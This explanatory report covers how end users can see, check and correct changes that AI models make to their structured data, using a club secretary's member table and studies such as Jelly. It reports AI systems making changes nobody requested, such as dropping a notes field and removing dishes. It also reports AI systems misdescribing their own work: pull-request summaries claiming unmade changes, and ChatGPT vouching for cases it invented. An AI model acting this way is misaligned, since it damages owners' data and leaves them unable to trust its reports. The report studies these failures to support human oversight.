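# How end users can check and control AI changes to their own structured data

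## What an AI can change in a person's structured data

Structured data is information organised into named fields, such as a table, a spreadsheet or a contact list. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now reorganise such data when asked in ordinary words. Some work inside the product that holds the data. For example, Airtable, an online database that people can use without programming, has a conversational assistant called Omni. Other models take a file that the user uploads and return a new one. Both kinds may change hundreds of entries at once, along with their layout.

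### Records, fields and schemas

A table holds information about one type of item. Each item has its own record, usually a row. Each column is a field, which holds one detail about every record, and the entry where a record and a field cross is a value. A field also has a type, which is the kind of data it accepts, such as text, a number or a date. A link connects a record to a record in another table, so four members of a family can link to one household without anyone typing the household's details four times. These are mostly Airtable's terms; spreadsheet users tend to say rows, columns and cells.

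The schema describes this organisation. It sets out the kinds of thing the data covers, the fields each kind has, the type of each field, and how the kinds link to one another. It can be stored as a separate document from the data. *Table Schema* (Walsh and Pollock, 2012) proposed an open format for such documents. A schema in this format lists the fields, each with a name and optionally a type, a description and rules for its values. It can also specify which field identifies a row and which fields refer to other tables. Such a document is useful because CSV, a plain-text format for tables, stores every value as characters without recording its type, so 01067 in a CSV file might be a postcode or the number 1,067.

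A private spreadsheet has a schema, even though it rarely comes with a document describing it. In *Schema Evolution in Interactive Programming Systems*, Edwards, Petricek and colleagues (2024) use "schema" to mean whatever constrains the shape of data, including unwritten expectations. For example, if everyone enters dates in a column, that column is in effect a date field.

A constraint is a rule that values must satisfy beyond having the right type. *Constraints*, a page in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, gives the example of a price that must be greater than zero. The database raises an error when anyone tries to store a price that isn't. Other constraints require a value to be present, to be unique in its column, or to match an existing record in a linked table. A value can satisfy all of these constraints and still be false. For example, a database can ensure that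 a member is linked to an existing household record, but not that the member lives in that household.

Constraints also help only if someone has added them to the database. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to write database updates that should follow six rules missing from the schema, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt did not mention the rules either, none of the 60 answers included any check. When the prompt listed all six, 40 of 60 answers guarded the update so that a forbidden change did nothing and produced no error message, and four had no guard at all. A rule that the owner has put in neither the schema nor the prompt, such as "our postcodes have five digits", therefore offers very little protection.

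### The secretary and the club's table

The end user owns the data and knows its content, but does not program for a living, or at all. This is a large group, since most programs are written by people whose expertise is in another field, as Ko, Abraham and colleagues observed in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*. These people care more about their own goals than about the software, and they often discover what they want only after the work has started. Earlier research that *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of AI agents for spreadsheets, draws on found that they also struggle to understand AI output and spreadsheets that somebody else built. Both problems apply to a table that an AI has just rebuilt, since it is AI output and the user did not build it.

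In *Malleable software in the age of LLMs*, Litt (2023) expected language models to let all computer users make small programs of their own. He warned that end users may "not even notice problems in the first place", whereas a skilled programmer can dismiss a model's silly suggestion. He did not think this made the idea unworkable, since people already get by with buggy spreadsheets.

For example, the secretary of a club might keep records of its 500 members in one table with five fields: name, address, phone, notes and last payment. She wants to sort the members by city and send one letter per household, so she asks an AI to split the addresses into street, city and postcode and to put households in their own table. The members table now has three address fields instead of one, and each member is linked to a record in a new households table. Nearly all of the changes are right, but the AI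 has made three errors.

- It stored the postcodes as numbers. A number has no leading zeros, so 01067 became 1067, and five members whose postcodes begin with a zero now have wrong ones.
- It put two unrelated people into one household. They live in flat 3 and flat 7 of the same building, and the AI compared only the street and the house number.
- It dropped the notes field, where the secretary had recorded over the years who prefers to pay in cash and who cannot manage the stairs.

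Nobody asked for the notes to go, and no error message appeared at any point.

### Kinds of change

A structural change alters the schema, while a value change alters what a field stores and leaves the schema as it was. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts structural changes into ten types: adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging columns, and doing the same to tables. *Automatic Recommendations for Evolving Relational Databases Schema* (2024), which concerns tools for database architects, includes "retype" among its column operations, and the club's postcodes show why retyping belongs on the list.

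| Change | Structure or values | In the club's table |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Structure | The members table gains a household field. |
| Remove | Structure | The notes field disappears. |
| Rename | Structure | The AI could have changed "phone" to "mobile" and left the numbers alone. |
| Split | Structure | One address field becomes street, city and postcode. |
| Merge | Structure | Joining those three fields again would restore a single address field. |
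| Retype | Structure | The postcode becomes a number where it used to be text. |
| Move to a new table | Structure | Households get their own table, with links from the members. |
| Fill in | Values | The AI enters a household for each of the 500 members. |
| Overwrite | Values | 1067 replaces 01067. |

The household request is the most demanding of these. Edwards and colleagues call the operation Extract Entity and illustrate it with a spreadsheet of orders in which the same customer's name and address appear on several rows. The system has to merge the duplicates, give each resulting customer an identifier, and replace the name and address in every order with that identifier. Deciding what counts as a duplicate takes judgement. In their example, rows belong to one customer when the name and address match exactly, so a single typo would split one customer into two. The club's AI made the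 opposite mistake by comparing too little. Repairing either mistake is a value change, because the tables and fields stay as they are and only the records and links need correcting.

When a schema changes, the values stored in it also have to change to fit, and so does any code that reads them. To build their collection, Zhang and colleagues kept a question about the data fixed, changed the schema (for instance, by splitting a patient's birthday into year, month and day), and adjusted the database query where the new schema required it. At the club, a template that prints envelope labels from the address field stops working once that field is gone, even though the new fields still hold every street and city.

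### Lossy and lossless changes

A change is lossy if nobody can work out the earlier data from the new data alone. Splitting an address into street, city and postcode is not lossy, because joining the parts restores the address, except perhaps for a comma. Dropping the notes is lossy, because nobody could reconstruct them from the names, phone numbers or payments. The secretary would need an older copy of the table to get them back.

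The postcodes fall in between. Their missing zeros are an error that long predates language models. Excel strips leading zeros by default so that it can do arithmetic on the values, according to Microsoft's help page *Keeping leading zeros and large numbers*, which includes postal codes among its examples. Setting a display format afterwards "will not restore leading zeros", but Excel's TEXT function can pad each code to a fixed length. That works if every member lives in a country with five-digit postcodes, since a four-digit value must then have lost a zero. If the club also has members in Austria, where postcodes have four digits, a four-digit value may be complete, and the secretary has to check the city to tell. Longer codes can lose digits permanently, because Excel keeps only 15 significant digits and turns any further ones into zeros. A 16-digit card number stored as a number can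 lose its last digit this way.

Whether the mistaken household loses information depends on where the AI put the addresses. In the club's new layout, each member keeps a street field that includes the flat number, so the secretary can still use the data to separate the two people. If the AI had moved the address into the household record and kept only one copy, one of the flat numbers would have been lost. Edwards and colleagues describe the same problem in a system that identifies customers only by name, which will merge two customers with the same name and discard the information that would tell them apart. They argue that every schema operation should have an inverse, but leave this case as an open issue.

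### Two routes by which models write

A model can change structured data by using operations that the software has defined in advance. It can also write its own program to alter the data, or a complete new file to replace the old one. *SheetAlign* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) distinguishes "predefined actions" from "executable programs" for spreadsheet agents, which are systems that let a model carry out a task in a workbook. Many systems combine the two. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives its model named tools for filling a range with a formula, clearing cells and deleting rows or columns, and lets it run Python code for whatever the tools do not cover.

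They named the common operations to make edits more reliable. Free code can express any change, but the model must then recreate basic spreadsheet behaviour each time, and small and medium-sized models in particular make mistakes doing this. Deleting a row shifts every row below it, so the next instruction lands in the wrong place. A carelessly written script can also confuse emptying a cell with deleting its row. Wang and colleagues point out that a program may also run without errors and still modify cells it should have left alone. In their tests with a small open model, 98.6% of program runs succeeded, but only 32.8% of the workbooks were correct.

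When an AI writes out a whole new file, it can also damage data it was not supposed to touch, because it has to reproduce all of it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested whether tools for targeted edits would reduce this damage. The four models tested with a basic set of tools did somewhat worse than they did without them, partly because they preferred to write out files even though they could have run code to make a precise edit. The test left out tasks that a short program could finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the result is weaker evidence about simple table work than about documents that need close reading.

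How the AI makes a change determines what anyone can show the owner afterwards. If it uses an operation such as "remove field: notes", software can list the operation in words the secretary understands, ask her before carrying it out, or keep the old field so that it can be restored. A script can remove the field without any instruction to delete it. For example, a script that builds a new members table from name, street, city, postcode, phone and last payment leaves out the notes. The secretary cannot read the script, and often it no longer exists. Kalumin and Deshpande observe that models frequently generate such code for a single task, after which it is thrown away. If the AI regenerates the whole file, a person or program has to compare the new version with the old one, if she kept it.

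Errors can also be hard to spot in a list of operations. "Link member to household 212" reads the same whether or not the member lives there, and the secretary would have to find the wrong link among 500.

Her new table looks tidier than the old one, and her knowledge of her members is more reliable than any model's output. Can she see what the AI changed, spot any errors, and fix them without undoing its other changes?

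## What it means to verify a change

Verifying a change means checking, with evidence other than the AI's own word, whether it is what the user wanted and nothing more. Showing the change on the screen helps but isn't enough, because the user may overlook it, misread it, or understand it but accept it without comparing it with the facts.

### Seeing, noticing, understanding and verifying

A change is visible if the user can find it in the interface without special skills. The loss of the notes field is visible in this sense, because anyone who reads the column headings will see that "notes" is missing. The secretary may still not notice, because she is looking at the address fields she asked for and a removed column leaves no gap.

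She may also notice a change and misunderstand it. Suppose she spots the postcode 1067, assumes she mistyped it years ago, and adds the missing leading zero. The zero vanishes again because the field now stores numbers. Until she realises that the AI changed the whole field from text to numbers, she has no reason to look for the other four damaged postcodes.

A user can also understand a change that is wrong. If the AI explains that it put members with the same street and house number into one household, she can understand the rule, find it sensible and approve it. But the rule wrongly combines flat 3 and flat 7, and she will only find that out from the records or from her own memory of the building.

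These steps don't always come in order. The secretary might see two names in one household and know at once that they are strangers, even if she has no idea how the AI matched them. She has verified one result, and found it wrong, without understanding the procedure. But she needs to understand the procedure to work out how far the error has spread.

### Three questions about a change

Only the user can judge whether the AI did what she meant, by comparing the result with her purpose. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) counts any part of a response that doesn't match the user's intent as a mistake. It describes three conclusions a user may reach: she is satisfied, she has found a mistake, or her intent was itself mistaken. The third would apply if the AI listed the households as the secretary asked, but on seeing the list she realised that two lodgers who share a flat should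 each get their own letter. She would then need to change her request.

A change can also match the user's intent but be incomplete. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which presents a test of AI edits to office files, gives the example of an analyst who asks for a correction to California's electricity total for January. The workbook has 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the source records have 20,075,477. The AI has to correct the workbook, a chart in a slide presentation and the conclusions that depend on the number. An AI that corrects only the workbook has "under-edited", and one that makes all the corrections but also rewrites the source records has "over-edited".

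To check whether an AI did what it says it did, someone has to compare its summary with the operations it carried out or with the data itself. The best evidence on how often summaries and changes differ comes from programming, where AI agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program with a description for human reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests automatically and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code, with rates from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. These figures are rough, because the scoring caught only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-checked set, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. Among 432 descriptions that human annotators judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code,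 45.4% described changes the agent hadn't made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits, which is compatible with a low rate of bad mismatches. The rates for tables may be different.

To check whether the AI changed anything else, a user can compare everything that should have stayed the same with an earlier copy of the data. The AI's summary isn't enough, because it can be accurate and still omit errors. For example, it might say, "I split the addresses into street, city and postcode, created a households table and linked all 500 members." All of that is true of the club's new table, but the table also has wrong postcodes, a false household and no notes. Without an earlier copy, the secretary can only compare the table with what she remembers.

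### How people check AI work on data

Of the 16 spreadsheet users in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% reported double-checking AI calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors they would have caught if they had done the work themselves.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) studied such checking in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* They recruited 22 people with experience of data analysis at a large software company, and asked them to imagine that an intern had asked an AI a question about a dataset and was unsure of the answer. The participants saw the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and its intermediate tables. Eight of the ten main tasks contained a real error by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that answers questions about data by writing and running programs. All the participants were already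 alert to mistakes because they had first done a practice task that contained one.

The researchers recorded 52 attempts at checking and sorted the behaviour into two kinds. In procedure-oriented checking, people examine what the AI did, mostly by reading its explanation and code. In data-oriented checking, they examine whether the data makes sense. People started with the procedure in 41 of the 52 attempts, but often turned to the data once something looked wrong. On 17 of the 31 occasions when a participant had noticed a possible issue but not yet confirmed an error, they examined the data next.

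Gu and colleagues also coded noticing an issue separately from reaching a verdict. Participants noticed at least one issue in 34 attempts. Since 39 attempts involved an analysis with an error, participants noticed no issue in at least five of those, even though they knew they were looking for errors.

Some of the most effective checks needed no code. One participant doubted a result because 2,800 flights seemed too many for one day. Another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. A third looked through the product table and found a brand called Nivea Men, which the AI had left out of a ranking of Nivea products. But reading the AI's procedure sometimes misled people. In a task about returned purchases, the AI had counted units when the question was about distinct products. One participant accepted the result because it matched what he expected, but he had based that expectation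 on the AI's own explanation and code, so his check was circular.

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) studied people with more technical skill, 20 participants who all knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Ten wrote queries by hand, and ten used an assistant built on GPT-4o that turned questions into SQL they could read and edit. Everyone attempted the same 12 tasks, with hints that named the relevant columns. The group with the assistant took 31% less time per query but got only 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the other group. With so few participants, the 18-point gap could be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the assistant kept timing out. The first version of the paper reported higher accuracy with the assistant, but the researchers dropped those figures because they couldn't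 trace them to graded answers.

In both groups, most wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error message and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten people with the assistant submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. People's satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Among the four users of the assistant whose spoken comments the researchers could analyse, 10 of the 23 tasks that drew a positive remark ended in a wrong answer. Confusion was a better signal, since both groups did worse on tasks where someone voiced it. These tasks involved reading data, and editing adds the risk of damaging it.

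### When the checker owns the data

Gu and colleagues' participants had the skills of analysts but had never seen the data before, so they spent part of each session learning what it meant. The secretary, by contrast, can't read code but has known some of these members for years.

Her knowledge helps most with the first question, whether the AI did what she meant. The *Jurassic World* objection relied on one fact from outside the dataset, and she knows hundreds of such facts, like who lives with whom and who moved last spring. Her knowledge helps much less with the second question. Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants could at least inspect the generated query. A person who doesn't know SQL can't do that, and the study doesn't establish whether another check could replace it. Gu and colleagues' findings are somewhat encouraging. Several of their participants didn't know Python, the language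 of the AI's code, but followed the steps by translating them into operations they knew from other tools. Others lost confidence when they couldn't follow the code, and one of them relied more on the original data as a result. Someone who can sort and filter a table could probably follow a step such as "members with the same street and house number share a household".

An owner's knowledge also has limits. The secretary can vouch for the members who come to meetings, but perhaps for few of the others. She also has to think of a fact at the right moment. She knows she kept notes on who can't manage the stairs, but nothing in the new table reminds her of them. She could say at once whether the people in flat 3 and flat 7 belong together, but nobody has asked her.

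### Tools that help with checking

Gordon and colleagues use the term "co-audit" for any tool-assisted way of checking AI output. Their ten design principles are informed suggestions from a one-day workshop at Microsoft in 2023 and the discussions after it, not experimental findings.

The first recommendation is not to rely only on the language model to check itself. Their example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a court filing and then asked it whether the cases in the filing were real. ChatGPT answered that they were, but it had made them up, and a judge fined the lawyer. The secretary would make the same mistake if she asked the AI whether it had kept all her data and took the answer as proof. A count of fields and records from the database software would be better evidence. Gu and colleagues also recommend that users distinguish what the AI generated from what ordinary software computed,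 because the software gives the same result every time for the same data.

Several principles concern what the tool shows. It should cite reliable sources, use visuals as well as text, link each part of the output to the part of the request it answers, and point users to the most likely errors first. Others concern the people involved. A tool can teach users to write better prompts, let them choose between several versions, or bring in a second person, such as the club's treasurer. The remaining two are to reuse existing tools for checking human work and to make sure a tool is worth the time its users spend on it each week.

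Two research prototypes for spreadsheets show how people who don't program might do this. The first translates the AI's code back into plain steps. A user who asks for average monthly sales sees that the program will create a new column and fill it with the sales column divided by 12. If the sales column already held monthly figures, she could spot the misunderstanding and edit the step. The second, ColDeco, adds helper columns that show the intermediate results of a calculation, and groups the rows by how the calculation behaved. In one example, a program builds initials from first, middle and last names, and ColDeco separates the rows that got initials from those that wrongly came out as missing values. Grouping the club's postcodes by length in a similar way would put the five damaged ones together, where the secretary could easily see them.

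Whether such tools improve accuracy seems to depend on their design. Ipeirotis and Zheng review two studies of people correcting AI-written queries. In the first, Ning and colleagues found that three kinds of interactive help did not make people significantly faster or more accurate than editing the query directly. In the second, Tian and colleagues tested SQLucid, which combines plain-language explanations with highlighting and direct editing. Its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, against 56% and 67% with two earlier tools. Gordon and colleagues warn that people can rely too much on the checking tool itself.

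### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and most edits may be fine. A check is worth making when

**p × L × d > C**

where *p* is the probability that the change contains an error, *L* is the loss if the error goes undetected (less the cost of repairing it once found), *d* is the chance that the check finds it, and *C* is the cost of the check. *L* and *C* have to be in the same unit, such as minutes.

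Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses an example in which a full check of a document takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes 600 minutes. If the check finds every error, it breaks even at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. If it finds only half of the errors, the break-even rate doubles to 9%. A quick partial check can be more worthwhile than a full one. Lijo had an AI reviewer look for planted errors in business briefs, and a single three-minute lookup found 32% of them. By the same formula, that lookup saves more time than it takes, on average, at any error rate above about 1.6%.

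The inequality applies to each check separately, and the result differs widely among the club's three errors. Reading the column headings takes perhaps ten seconds and would almost certainly reveal the missing notes. If replacing the notes would take ten hours of phone calls, the check is worth doing even if only one edit in 3,600 drops a field. Confirming the households of all 500 members, at ten seconds each, takes 83 minutes. If a wrong household leads to one misdirected letter and a quarter of an hour of apologies, that check isn't worth doing to find a single mistake, even when she is certain the mistake is there. She would do better to check only doubtful cases, such as households whose members have different surnames.

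Lijo also asks how long a person should go on checking. He assumes that the chance of having found an error after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute is worth less than the one before, and checking isn't worth starting if the error rate is below κ/L, where *L* is the loss from a missed error less the time to repair it. With κ at 5 minutes and *L* at 590 (600 less 10), this threshold is about 0.85%. The best checking time is a little over 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and under a minute at 1%. As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, a person who checks optimally responds to a better model by checking less, so just as many errors get through.

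All of this requires the user to know *p*, which she usually doesn't. When Lijo told his AI reviewer that the error rate was 3%, though it was 30%, the reviewer skipped the check in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he gave it the true rate, none of the briefs had a wrong figure. The experiment didn't test people, but anyone who uses too low a value for *p* in the inequality will check too little. Estimating *p* well takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that errors occur in fewer than 4.5% of edits, a user would need to check about 67 edits of the same kind and find no errors, and the secretary may never make that many.

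When errors are rare, it is reasonable to skip the check on any one edit. Suppose 1% of edits go wrong and the times are the same as in Lijo's example. Checking one edit takes 27 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 6 minutes, so she should skip it. Over 100 edits, though, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes wrong, and the expected loss from never checking is 600 minutes. Checking every edit would take even longer, at 2,700 minutes. She can do better by checking several edits together. If one 27-minute check can find an error from any of the edits since the last check, it is worth doing once five edits have accumulated, because the expected loss has then reached 30 minutes.

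Even this understates the harm of skipping the check, because it treats the loss as fixed, and an error left in the table tends to do more harm over time. The secretary may print labels from the bad postcodes, ask for further changes that build on the false household, or delete the old copy that still has the notes.

Laban and colleagues measured how damage accumulates over a series of edits. They gave models pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merging the files again, so a perfect model would return the original document. After 20 edits, the best three models of spring 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Newer models have since replaced these, and models in the test did better on databases and program code than on prose. The errors were few but severe, and a short trial predicted the final result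 poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 91.5% and 91.1% of the content after two edits, but only 48.3% and 64.1% after 20.

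## Schema views: showing the structure the AI has changed

A schema view is a part of the interface that shows the schema separately from the data and the screens people use to work with it. For the club's new table, it would list members and households, the fields of each, and the link between them. This list takes about ten lines however many members the club has, so the secretary could read it after every edit. Whether reading it would help her depends on which errors it shows and whether she can recognise them.

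*Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model* (Cao, Jiang and Xia, 2025) describes Jelly, a prototype with a schema view, and a trial of Jelly with users.

### How Jelly builds an interface

Jelly creates small applications on request, such as one for planning a dinner party or a trip. Other AI tools do this by writing program code. Cao and colleagues object that each new prompt may replace the code with something quite different, and that it is unclear what should happen to the data when its structure has to change. In Jelly, the language model first writes a schema, and fixed rules turn it into screens.

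One of their examples begins with the prompt "give me a weekly meal plan". The model works out what the user is trying to do and writes an "object-relational" schema, which describes objects and the references between them. One object stands for the whole task and has a start date, an end date and a list of daily plans. The others stand for the kinds of thing the task involves, such as recipes, ingredients and grocery stores. Cao and colleagues call these entities, and they call an entity's fields attributes. Every attribute has one of four types:

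- A single value, such as a date.
- A dictionary, which is a set of labelled values, such as the nutrition facts for a recipe.
- A pointer to another entity, such as the store that sells an ingredient.
- An array, which is a list of single values or pointers, such as the dishes on a menu.

An array can't contain dictionaries. If several entities would share the same dictionary, it becomes a separate entity that the others point to. The secretary asked for something similar when she wanted households in their own table.

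The model also writes a dependency graph, which describes how one part of the data responds to changes in another. Each dependency has a source, a target, a mechanism and a relationship. The mechanism is either "validate" or "update". A "validate" dependency can reject a hotel check-out date that falls before the check-in date, and the interface highlights the problem. An "update" dependency can recalculate a dish's total calories when the quantity of an ingredient changes. The relationship gives the rule, in JavaScript where code can express it and otherwise in ordinary language for a model to interpret.

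The system then adds data. Cao and colleagues designed it to accept files from the user and information from other services, but the prototype relies mainly on data that the model generates. Finally, the model labels each attribute with its role, how to display it, and whether the user may edit it. For example, a start date with the display label "time" is shown as a calendar. The user sees a main panel for the task and can open a panel for each entity, shown as a list, a table or a map.

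### Changing the schema afterwards

When the user asks for a change, the model identifies whether it affects the schema, the data or both. It then writes a series of operations of the form {Target, Action, Specifications}. The target is the entity or attribute to change. The action can add, remove or update something, and actions on data can also cluster, filter or sort it. The specifications give details, such as the name of a new attribute.

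Cao and colleagues introduce Jelly with a dinner-party scenario in which the host types "Alice and I are both vegan". Jelly adds a field for dietary restrictions to every guest and fills it in for the two of them. It also adds a field to every dish to flag the unsuitable ones, so the host's one sentence changes the structure of two entities. At the club, the loss of the notes would be written as {members, remove, notes}.

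Moving the households into their own table is harder to express this way. Adding, removing and updating can in theory produce any structure, but Cao and colleagues warn that breaking a large change into many small ones makes errors more likely. Their example is turning a list of publications, each with its authors, into a list of authors, each with their publications. They suggest giving such changes their own operation. *SchemaLink* (Cavalleri, Perlasca and colleagues, 2026) does this in a graphical schema editor for people who curate biomedical data. A user selects part of the diagram and picks one of 43 AI-assisted operations from a menu. One of these extracts attributes from an entity to create a new entity, which is what the secretary needs.

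Jelly's sidebar has the schema view above the chat. With each user message, Jelly saves the data model and the interface as they were at that point, so clicking an old message restores that version. Changes the user makes with the mouse also appear as entries in the chat.

In Jelly, users can edit values directly and delete an attribute with a button next to its name, but they have to ask the AI to add or modify one. If the secretary noticed that the postcode had become a number, she would have to rely on the model that made the mistake to correct it. In SchemaLink, she could change the type herself in a side panel. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) cites a study in which users of AI-generated video-conferencing environments also needed ways to constrain and correct the system's changes, and it reports a similar problem with mis-specified features in its own trial.

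### What the two evaluations of Jelly found

To test the schemas, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 25 tasks and write a short prompt and a more detailed one for each. GPT-4o generated data models from these 50 prompts, with 197 entities, 1,052 attributes and 232 dependencies in total. Two coders who knew database schemas rated every entity and attribute on a four-point scale. They judged about 94% of the entities and a similar share of the attributes "necessary and expected". Of the dependencies, 91.5% described the relationship correctly and 96.9% used the right mechanism. The usual mistakes were swapping source and target and repeating a link already in the schema.

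The coders rated only what the model had produced, so the 94% doesn't account for fields that the model should have included but left out.

The user study had eight participants, all students and research scientists aged 21 to 28 who used AI tools every day. An experimenter led each of them through the dinner-party example, and then they spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks they had chosen. The researchers lost one person's data, which left 14 tasks and 120 follow-up messages. These messages contained 118 requests for a recognisable change. Of these, 86 concerned the schema (57 additions, 19 updates and 10 removals) and 32 concerned the data. The share of requests that concerned the schema was highest when people were learning about a subject (92%) and lower when they were planning something (65%).

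Cao and colleagues counted three failures in the 120 messages. Jelly could not make the text smaller for one participant. Another asked for different types of activity in separate rows, but Jelly added a "type" field to each activity instead. When the participant repeated the request, nothing changed.

This count covers requests that Jelly did not carry out, but it leaves out changes that nobody requested, of which there was at least one. When a participant asked for the dietary restrictions of all guests, Jelly applied them and also removed the dishes that broke them. Cao and colleagues report this as a success because it anticipated what the user needed. The removal probably did little harm in a menu that the AI had suggested. But an AI could in the same way drop the club's notes, which took years to collect, because a mailing doesn't need them.

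Three of the eight participants found the schema view useful for inspecting the structure and understanding changes, while the others relied mainly on the generated screens. One of the three asked for daily weather in a travel itinerary, then checked the schema view to confirm that the itinerary had a new field before going to the generated screen. Participants also liked the chat history because they could return to an earlier state when the AI's changes weren't quite what they wanted. According to the researchers, seeing the structure gave people confidence that the AI had not altered their work unpredictably.

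The study can't show whether that confidence was justified. It had no comparison group that used Jelly without the schema view, and the researchers planted no errors for people to find. Looking up the weather field confirmed that a requested change had happened, but it would not have revealed that another field had disappeared unless the participant remembered that field. A better test would give two groups the same edits, some with faults such as a missing field, and give only one group the schema view. The researchers could then count the faults each group found and the good edits each group wrongly rejected.

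### How good model-made schemas are

The more often models get the structure wrong, the more errors a schema view can reveal. Two evaluations from 2026 report much worse results than the 94% for Jelly, largely because they also penalise the model's omissions.

In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling*, Félix, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) wrote three increasingly complex descriptions of a hospital access control system, avoiding technical terms as an untrained client would. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 designed a database from each description, and the researchers marked the designs against a 26-item checklist. The best combination of model and prompt satisfied 65% of the items overall, but only a third of those about completeness, such as whether the design included every necessary entity and relationship.

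A user who judges a schema by how easy it is to read could approve one that is badly incomplete. With one prompting method, Qwen-3 scored 100% for clarity and 0% for completeness. One of its designs combined all hospital roles into a single "employee" entity and left out physicians and nurses, although each needed a different professional registration number.

GPT-5.1 more often added things nobody had asked for. In one design, it linked each visit to both a hospital and a department, although the department already belonged to a hospital. The database could then record a visit to hospital A in a department of hospital B. In the same way, if the club's AI stored an address with each household as well as with each member, the two addresses could conflict.

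In the best-scoring method, the same model checked its design in response to a second prompt and corrected the errors in response to a third. For GPT-5.1, this method cost about seven times as much as a simple prompt with one example and still did not meet most completeness criteria. The differences between methods were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the test used only three descriptions of one hospital system.

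Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, used a much larger collection of 902 schemas. Of these, 757 had a written description of requirements, from which five models had to design the database. The researchers scored the designs with F1, which combines the share of the model's elements that were in the reference schema with the share of the reference's elements that the model found. The best scores were 0.60 for tables and 0.26 for links between tables, where 1 is perfect.

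These scores understate the models' ability. The comparison required matching names, so a sensible design with different names counted as wrong. The requirements also left out many links. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote an exhaustive description of an existing schema, another model rebuilt the links from it with a score of 0.91 on one of the three collections. Models seem to be good at writing down a structure that someone has fully specified, but much worse at guessing what a person had in mind.

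The secretary named the three parts of the address and asked for households, but she left the AI to guess much else, including that a postcode is text and that the notes should stay. Unlike the models in these tests, her AI had an existing table to work from, so their error rates don't apply directly to it. Chakrabarti and colleagues recommend stating structural details in the request and checking data types and links before anyone uses the result.

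### Whether the view matches the stored data

The secretary can rely on a schema view only if it shows the actual structure of her data. The safest way to ensure this is to have ordinary software generate the view from the schema that the database enforces. Jelly comes close because it generates both the view and the screens from the same data model, but it also generates most of its data to fit that model. Cao and colleagues point out that with a real database, the interface's schema might not correspond directly to the database's schema, and they leave translating between the two to future work. If the translation is faulty, the secretary could miss a field that the database still holds, or see one that no longer contains data.

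Even a correct schema can differ from what appears on the screen. In a sample specification for Jelly, a phone number has the type "string" (text) but the display label "number". If a postcode had the same combination and the display removed leading zeros, the secretary would see 1067 and try to repair it, although the database still held 01067.

Some designers avoid a second representation. *Sculpin* (Horowitz, Hayatpur and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for reorganising data in JSON, a text format that many websites use to exchange information. Users select parts of the data and move or change them in small steps, with the data visible throughout. Horowitz and colleagues argue that elements can get lost when a tool replaces the data with another representation. Their example is Gneiss, an earlier tool that presents JSON as a kind of spreadsheet and can't process some JSON structures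 as a result. Working directly on the data avoids this problem, but users lose the main advantage of a schema view, which is not having to look through the data.

A description written by the AI is the least reliable schema view. Chakrabarti and colleagues had models summarise schemas in one short paragraph of plain English. In one collection of databases, which averaged 23 columns each, GPT-5.4-mini's summaries included only 37% of the tables and columns. With a prompt for every detail, they included 100%. The absence of the club's notes from a short summary is therefore weak evidence that the field is gone.

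Data types were harder to preserve, and the postcode error is a data type error. The researchers had another model rebuild the schemas from the descriptions and checked whether each field had the right type and rule about empty values. For GPT-5.4-mini's exhaustive descriptions, the F1 score was 0.74 in one collection but only 0.35 in the one with the smaller databases, where peculiarities in the reference data may have lowered it.

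### Whether non-experts can read it

Researchers studied how non-experts read schemas long before language models, because database designers have to show their plans to the people who will use the system. Juhn and Naumann (1985), in *The Effectiveness of Data Representation Characteristics on User Validation*, gave 30 business students a schema for a university database with 10 entities and 14 relationships. Each student saw it in one of four formats. Two were diagrams with lines between the entities, and two were lists of tables and their columns. One of the lists also had lines connecting the columns that tables shared.

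The students with diagrams, for example, found more relationships between students and faculty and were better at working out how many records of one kind could belong to a record of the other. At the club, that would mean seeing that a household can have several members but a member can belong to only one household. The groups with diagrams still averaged only about 4.7 out of 10 on these questions, while the group with plain lists averaged 2.7. The group with plain lists did better on questions about identifiers, the fields that distinguish one record from another. It scored 3.7 out of 8, compared with 2.3 and 2.6 for the groups with diagrams, but the overall difference among the four formats on those questions could be due to chance.

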